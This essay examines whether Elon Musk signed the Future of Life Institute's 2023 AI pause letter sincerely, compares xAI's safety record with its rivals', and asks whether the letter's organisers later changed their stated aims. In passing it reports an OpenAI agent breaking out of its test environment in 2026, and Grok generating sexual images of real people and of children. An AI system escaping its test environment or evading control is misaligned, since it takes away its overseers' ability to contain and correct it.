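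On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quotes Musk's whole response: "Dario is right." *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI but only agreement from Musk. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) argues that Musk gave up nothing by saying so.

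Grech's complaint is fair, and it applies equally to Musk's 2023 signature. But Grech also points out that Altman, like Musk, said nothing to defend the idea in the days after President Trump rejected it.

Musk's other remarks in 2026 were mixed. In July, The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reported that he took a philosophical view of AI's advance in an interview recorded the day before OpenAI revealed the breakout from its test environment. Two months later he agreed that the industry should slow down. Three weeks after that, he said he would rename his AI business, by then owned by SpaceX, to SpaceXSI. Constantin's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (2026) reports that the change followed an order from Trump to call AI "super intelligence". Adopting Trump's preferred term was an odd choice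 for someone who had just disagreed with him about the speed of development, though a name is little evidence of what a company will build.

In May of that year, Musk announced a large deal between SpaceX and Anthropic. Krietzberg (2026), in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, asks whether xAI was leaving the race to build the strongest models and turning to renting out computing power. If Musk's computers help Anthropic to train or run its models, he is speeding up a competitor for money. That fits neither a wish to slow his rivals nor a wish to slow everybody, so the simplest explanation for the deal is commercial.

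### Support for a law that would have covered xAI

The best evidence for Musk's sincerity is that in August 2024, when California's legislature was about to vote on a bill called SB 1047, he wrote that it was "a tough call" but that the state should "probably" pass it. The bill covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

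Musk knew that such a law would soon apply to him. xAI was then starting up Colossus, a supercomputer that contained 100,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, according to OpenAI's court filing. If each chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole machine would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ and pass the bill's limit in about 29 days. The pause letter, by contrast, had set its limit at a level xAI could not yet reach.

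Musk's support for SB 1047, which would have been binding, does not fully distinguish between the sincere and strategic players in the payoff table. If a law makes it impossible to race alone, the only outcomes left are a joint pause and a joint race, and both players prefer the pause. His support does count against the cruder suspicion that he wanted rules only for other people. But SB 1047 required much less than a pause, since a developer with a safety plan could have trained a model of any size. His support therefore shows that he accepted oversight in 2024, but not that he would have accepted a halt.

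Musk has been selective about regulation since then. In July 2025, xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused all of it. That December, xAI sued California to block a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. These choices are consistent with Musk taking catastrophic risk seriously and disliking most other regulation, but they also protect xAI's data.

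### How carefully xAI has behaved

By most public measures, xAI has been less careful than the other leading American companies, though a founder who feared catastrophe would presumably run an unusually careful laboratory.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X (formerly Twitter), and xAI apologised. A day or so after the posts, the company released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called this irresponsible. xAI published the report only in August. FLI also graded seven companies on safety that July. xAI and Meta each got a D, Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while two Chinese companies failed. Around the new year, users got Grok to create sexual images of real people without their consent. According to Axios, the chatbot also generated explicit images of children. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand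 at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial.

xAI's competitors also fell short. In spring 2025 Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. The agent that broke out that summer was OpenAI's. Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause. Some of Grok's worst behaviour, such as the racist posts, was also public and embarrassing, while a serious failure inside a laboratory may be neither, so counting scandals probably makes xAI look worse by comparison than it was. Even so, xAI's late reports and low grade put it behind its closest American competitors on matters that all of them control and that any founder worried about catastrophe could have insisted on.

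Testimony at the trial suggests how Musk might justify this. Brockman recalled him telling OpenAI's staff in February 2018 that he would not work on safety at Tesla because catching up mattered most. "If the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose," Musk said, by Brockman's account. Joshua Achiam, a researcher who was at the meeting, testified that Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he feared what somebody else would do with it. Achiam told him this was reckless, and Musk called him a "jackass". KTVU reports that Brockman's stake in OpenAI could be worth more than $30 billion and that Achiam's was worth more than $50 million, so neither was a neutral witness. But their accounts support each other, and the motive they attribute to Musk is not discreditable.

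If that was his reasoning, a laboratory that is behind should first catch up and then become careful once it has influence. Grok 4 led several public benchmarks when it came out, so xAI had caught up, at least for a while, but it still released the model before publishing a safety report. One release is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company that puts off safety until it is winning may never consider itself far enough ahead.

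Musk's record fits mixed motives better than a single one. He warned about AI years before he had a company to protect from OpenAI, and he endorsed a law that would have covered xAI. But he also hid xAI when he signed the letter, did not offer to stop its work, and ran it less cautiously than his main rivals ran their companies. His fears about AI and his business interests both gave him reason to think powerful AI was safest in his own hands. In 2015, 2018 and 2023 he tried to create or control a rival to the leading AI developer, and each time he could describe this as a safety measure. Musk himself may not know which motive is stronger, and outsiders have no good way to find out.

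### Musk's conduct and the case for a pause

If Musk signed the letter while secretly building his own AI company, people should think less of him, but his insincerity would not make FLI wrong about the race between AI labs or the lack of oversight.

Musk's conduct supports FLI's description of the race. He had warned about AI for years and said publicly that he would pause it if he could, yet he decided it was best to compete. Kyle Kosic, who had left OpenAI to join xAI, said at the launch that the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities", which also gave the company a safety argument for entering the race. Appeals to conscience are unlikely to stop people who disagree with the warning if even those who agree with it find reasons to join.

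Musk's conduct is also awkward for FLI's remedy. FLI first called for a voluntary pause, and one of the letter's most famous signatories was preparing for that to fail before the letter was published. FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and Musk's case shows why verification mattered, since hardly anyone outside his circle could have said in March 2023 what he was building. FLI should also have asked signatories to declare any AI company they owned or were starting. It should have thought more about setting the limit at GPT-4, too, because this let every developer below that level present its commercial interest as restraint.

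Musk's statements give little support to reading the letter as a forecast. On the day he launched xAI, he put superintelligence five or six years away and thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. He was not predicting disaster from GPT-4's successor, and if he had been, it would be hard to explain why he set out to build such a model himself. His behaviour is also not evidence of what anyone else meant by signing. Bengio and Marcus had no competing laboratory that stood to benefit, and Mostaque ran his openly.

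Musk signed FLI's letter, which said that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". He then decided on his own to go ahead with xAI, based on a guess about what his rivals would do. Under the rules FLI was asking for, he would have had to persuade an outside body first.

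## Whether the explanations changed after the fact

Musk gave his explanations after xAI had made his signature look odd. A critic can suspect that the letter's organisers and other signatories, like Musk, decided what they had meant once they knew how things had turned out.

### The charge of revision

In the letter, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to "immediately" pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the best then on the market. It wrote that the time for outside review was "now" and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies were slow. It did not ask for a public debate or mention that experts were afraid to speak.

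Six months after the letter appeared, no laboratory had stopped, but the letter had become famous. AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the "pause" letter*, a repost of Tegmark's interview with MIT Technology Review, quotes him as saying that the "key goal" was "to mainstream the conversation". Aguirre told Axios in the same week that the British summit process was the best bet for "slowing down" AI, which Axios called "a subtle reframing" of the six-month pause. On this view, the organisers redefined the letter's goal to match what it had achieved.

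A related suspicion is that the signatories later played down their fears of disaster. On the letter's first anniversary, Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) pointed out that a disaster does not become likely because people can imagine it. If the signatories had expected the next model to cause one, it would be very convenient for them to say afterwards that they had only objected to racing.

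### What each person said, early and late

Six people left enough on record to compare their earlier and later explanations. FLI's FAQ stands in for Aguirre's explanation in March 2023, because he said little under his own name that month about the letter's aims.

| | At the time | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | March–April 2023. Pause: gave no odds. Next model: no specific claim. Harm: extinction by superintelligence "in coming decades". Ends when: safety standards and plans are in place. | September 2023. Pause: never expected an immediate one. Next model: no specific claim, but AGI probably very close. Harm: loss of control, after many lesser disasters. Ends when: companies meet safety standards. |
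| Aguirre | 31 March 2023 (FAQ). Pause: the "central hope". Next model: no specific claim. Harm: misuse, misled users, and profound effects if AGI comes. Ends when: six months are over. | September 2023–March 2024. Pause: did not say what he had expected. Next model: riskier by an unknown amount. Harm: misinformation, lost jobs, new weapons, concentrated power. Ends when: developers show outsiders that it is safe. |
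| Bengio | April 2023. Pause: "slim" hope. Next model: people would probably misuse GPT-4 and its descendants. Harm: disinformation, concentrated power. Ends when: national and international rules exist. | April 2025–September 2026. Pause: said only that nobody paused. Next model: no specific claim. Harm: mainly AI that escapes human control. Ends when: independent experts find a system safe to train and deploy. |
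| Marcus | February–April 2023. Pause: no realistic chance. Next model: a stronger version of a flawed product. Harm: misinformation, cybercrime. Ends when: regulators can check safety in stages. | September 2023–September 2026. Pause: did not revisit the odds. Next model: GPT-5 disappointed him. Harm: unreliable AI with too much power. Ends when: people can trust and control AI. |
| Musk | March–April 2023. Pause: leading developers would not listen. Next model: no specific claim. Harm: "civilization destruction". Ends when: did not say. | June 2023–July 2026. Pause: thought nobody would agree. Next model: no specific claim. Harm: AI far smarter than people. Ends when: did not say. |
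| Tallinn | April 2023. Pause: at least a 10% chance. Next model: about a 7% risk of disaster per tenfold increase in computing power. Harm: the end of human life. Ends when: the risk is low enough, with no figure. | September 2023. Pause: did not say. Next model: no figure. Harm: systems that companies have not shown to be safe. Ends when: did not say, but wanted regulation. |

None of the six expected a pause at first and later denied having expected one. Only Tallinn gave a numerical estimate of the danger of the next step in training, in April 2023.

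### What the dates rule out

The letter could embarrass its signatories if no pause happened, or if a company released something stronger than GPT-4 and no disaster followed. It was fairly clear by late April 2023 that there was no pause, but no company had clearly released a stronger model by the end of September. Tegmark's interviews that month therefore can't have been attempts to explain away a harmless successor to GPT-4. Only later accounts, such as Aguirre's anniversary essay and Bengio's talks, can be accused of revising earlier claims about danger, and those largely repeat what the same people or FLI had said in spring 2023.

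By September everyone knew there had been no pause, which makes it harder to tell whether Tegmark had wanted a debate all along or had just thought of that explanation. In either case he would have told a journalist that he wanted a debate, so we need evidence from before his interviews.

Bengio and Marcus both explained why they had signed in April, within a week or two of the letter. Bengio wrote that he had signed "to alert the public", and he treated it as an open question whether the letter would persuade the technology giants. Marcus wrote that he had signed so that people would speak up together. A week or two of silence from the companies was hardly a failure that anyone needed to explain away, although a critic could point out that no laboratory had stopped by then.

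Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had attributed the same purpose to the letter even earlier, from outside FLI. In an interview released on 31 March, he said he thought its organisers had "intended it as a conversation starter". *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he liked the letter's spirit but would not commit to a pause. Pichai had an interest in this interpretation, since a company can welcome a conversation without stopping anything, but he could not have taken it from the explanations that Tegmark gave six months later.

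There is also some early evidence for Tegmark's aim. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said it felt the letter had "given voice to a huge undercurrent of concern", including among leading researchers. That describes an effect rather than an aim, and FLI may have added it after 31 March. But Tallinn said in mid-April that he and his colleagues had set out to create common knowledge of the worry, so Tegmark did not invent the aim in September. The charge of revision still has some force, because nobody has produced a statement from the time showing that this was his *key* goal in March. He may have started calling a real but secondary aim the key one after it turned out to be the one the letter had achieved.

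The case that Aguirre changed his explanation is weaker. FLI had asked in the letter for "a stepping back from the dangerous race", which is close to slowing down, and the six months were ending when he spoke to Axios. In an FLI statement that week, he said the letter "wasn't just a warning; it proposed policies", a claim readers can check against the seven measures in the letter. He also said that the steering wheel and brakes for AI "don't even exist right now".

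Musk's later statement, "I didn't think anyone would agree", is consistent with what he said at the time, which was that developers would not listen. His account of the harm did not change either. Fox News' *Elon Musk signs letter calling for pause of AI development* quotes him as saying, soon after the letter, that the probability of civilisation's destruction might be small but was "non-trivial". When he explained his signature, he did not mention his grievance against OpenAI, the company that a pause would have affected most. Fortune (2023) reports that on 17 February, five weeks before the date on the letter, he complained that OpenAI had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft".

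The remedy Musk proposes has also changed. In June 2023 he wanted strong regulation. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he wanted the leading companies to review one another's models before release, with government as a last resort. FLI had asked for "independent outside experts". A rival laboratory is not independent in that sense, because it might exaggerate a competitor's faults, or overlook them in the hope that the competitor would do the same for it.

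The largest changes concern the harm people feared and the conditions for ending a pause. Bengio made loss of control central to his explanation. The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, but Aguirre later called for one that lasts until developers can demonstrate safety, which might mean indefinitely. That is a much bigger request, and FLI can't count the 2023 signatures as support for it, because a signatory who wanted only a few months' pause did not agree to it.

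### Accounts that cannot all be right

People can sign the same letter for different reasons without any of them being mistaken. Their explanations conflict when they give different purposes for the letter itself.

If Tegmark is right that the letter's key goal was to make people feel safe discussing the danger, it had largely succeeded by September 2023. Tallinn spoke as if it had, saying in FLI's statement that he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and see how people responded, and that the results were "mindblowing". But Aguirre wrote that autumn that one of the important things about the pause was that it "actually happens", and if that was the letter's purpose, it had failed. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, Marcus gave the letter some credit for the new attention to AI policy, but he told FLI that there had been "lots of photo opportunities"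 and not enough action.

The letter's text fits Aguirre's account better than Tegmark's. In it, FLI told laboratories, developers and governments what each should do. A reader would not guess from it that the main purpose was to reassure nervous researchers. Tegmark may still be right about his own motive, but he told MIT Technology Review that this was the key goal "of the letter", which others helped to write and thousands signed.

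The signatories also disagree about what the letter covered. Russell said the real reason for the request was to have precautions in place before companies deploy a system to millions of people. Bengio correctly wrote in April that the letter "only talks about systems that are not yet developed". Harari remembered it as a warning of an alien takeover, while Bengio remembered it as a request about governance. The text contains support for both accounts because FLI had written a compromise.

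### Was it candid to ask?

If the organisers expected no pause, they asked the public to support one without mentioning that expectation in the letter, which some people find dishonest.

Asking for something is different from predicting it. A trade union may open wage talks by asking for 10% when it expects 5%, and nobody calls this a lie, because both sides know how such talks work. Bengio himself drew a comparison with climate campaigners, who keep asking for emissions cuts that governments fail to make. FLI drew a grander comparison in the newsletter that announced the letter, where Akhil promised to explain why the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition were "relevant today".

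The Franck Report and the Szilárd petition were protests by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb. The Franck Report, written in June 1945 by a committee led by the physicist James Franck, urged the American government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. In July, Leo Szilárd and about 70 colleagues asked President Truman not to use it unless Japan had seen detailed terms of surrender and refused them. In a note sent with an early draft, Szilárd told the colleagues he was asking to sign that the chance of influencing events might be small, but that it mattered for scientists to go on record. Few people now think worse of him for asking, but his openness with them about the odds makes the comparison uncomfortable for FLI.

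In its FAQ, FLI answered the question "What do you expect in 6 months?" with its "central hope", that the companies would pause and coordinate. People can hope for things they don't expect, so the answer wasn't false, but it didn't say what FLI expected. FLI also cited the halt in recombinant DNA research, which did happen, as proof that such things had been done before. Mollman reports that Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called the proposed pause "not plausibly implementable", and that Hinton thought the research would go on in China. Tegmark could have replied that he did not expect a pause either. Instead, in April 2023, he mocked the objection about China and said nobody would win the race.

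An organiser with little hope of success has a respectable reason for keeping quiet about it, because in a collective-action problem a gloomy forecast can help cause the failure. Suppose three companies would each pause only if they thought it more likely than not that both of the others would. If each company thinks each rival is 80% likely to pause, independently of the other, the chance that both do is 64%, and all three pause. If the organiser then admits to having little hope, and the 80% falls to 60%, the chance that both rivals pause drops to 36%, and none of the companies pauses.

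The defence that voicing doubts would have made a pause less likely works only for an organiser who thought a pause was possible. It fits Tallinn, who said he gave one at least a 10% chance. It fits Tegmark less well, because if he was sure there would be no immediate pause, his silence could not have protected the chance of one. His silence did protect the letter's publicity, since a demand makes a better headline when its author hasn't said he expects everyone to refuse it.

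Nothing Tegmark said in 2023 suggests that he did not want a pause, which would have been worse. Albergotti reports that in September he was still arguing that safety standards would bring one about. FLI's fault was modest. Bengio and Marcus both admitted within weeks that they had little or no hope of a pause, and they kept supporting the letter. Tegmark could have done the same, but he waited until September. The delay left him open to the charge that he had changed his explanation, and it gives readers of FLI's later appeals a reason to wonder which demands FLI expects anyone to meet.

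### What could show the letter wrong

Reading the letter as a call for oversight, rather than a prediction, defends it against the charge that it was a false alarm. But this defense may be too strong. The signatories could cite any accident as support, while a year without one wouldn't count against them, and an argument that no event could count against deserves suspicion.

The case for a pause rested on at least three predictions about what would happen without one: companies would keep racing, none would stop alone, and the law would lag behind. Each could have turned out false, and if they all had, the case would have been very weak. The claim that racing without checks is dangerous is separate and needs its own evidence.

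Companies did keep racing. Between 12 and 24 November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic each released a new leading model. About a week later, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, delaying other projects to improve ChatGPT because Google was catching up. The companies were still racing in July 2026, when Quiroz-Gutierrez described them as releasing new models at "a lightning pace".

The signatories deserve only a little credit for predicting that the race would continue, because almost everybody expected it. Suppose a supporter of the letter had given continued racing a 99% chance and a critic had given it 90%. Someone who had found the two equally credible beforehand should now give the supporter about a 52% chance of being right.

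The claim about stopping alone would be clearly refuted if a leading laboratory halted the training of its next model for safety while its rivals carried on. No leading company is publicly known to have done this in 2025 or 2026, and the nearest cases are much smaller. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open model, one that anyone could download, for more safety tests, then released it in early August. This delayed a release by weeks but did not halt training, and the model was not OpenAI's strongest. In 2026, by FLI's account, Anthropic abandoned its promises to pause unsafe development. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both backed a slowdown that September, but neither company halted training.

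The signatories had no special foresight here either. Pichai had made the same point two days after the press began to cover the letter, asking what good it would do to tell his engineers to stop "if others aren't doing that". The record shows only that companies *would* not stop alone, though FLI and Tegmark had come close to saying that they *could* not. Bengio rejected that excuse at the UN in September 2026. If he is right, the collective-action problem explains less than the organisers thought in 2023, and the companies' own choices explain more.

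The claim about the law was the riskiest of the three, because some people expected governments to keep up. Aguirre, briefly one of them, told Axios in September 2023 that he hoped American legislation would pass in 2024. That same month Tegmark told TIME that regulation had moved more slowly than he would have predicted five years earlier. Tegmark's pessimism proved more accurate. Congress passed no general law on AI safety in 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and Canada's bill lapsed. In February 2026, when the American defence department issued an ultimatum, Tegmark was still complaining that people's safety and basic rights depended on "a company's internal policy".

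A critic can fairly say that the letter's supporters underrated what legislatures would do. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and the next month California passed a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But both laws mostly require companies to assess, document and report risks. Neither makes a company show that a larger model will be safe before training it, so the law still requires less than the letter's rule that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once there is good reason for confidence in them.

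That success is awkward for FLI. In 2024 Aguirre described the problem as one of speed, with rules advancing but technology advancing faster. A pause is a sensible remedy if laws are merely slow, but Trump chose to revoke the order and, in September 2026, to reject a slowdown. More than three years after the letter, the United States still had no agency that could license the training of a powerful model. The six months FLI asked for would have ended in September 2023, and on this record American lawmakers would probably not have had an agency ready by then. FLI can answer that a real pause would have changed the politics, because companies waiting to resume would have pressed Congress for rules instead of lobbying against them, but no company paused, so nobody can test that claim.
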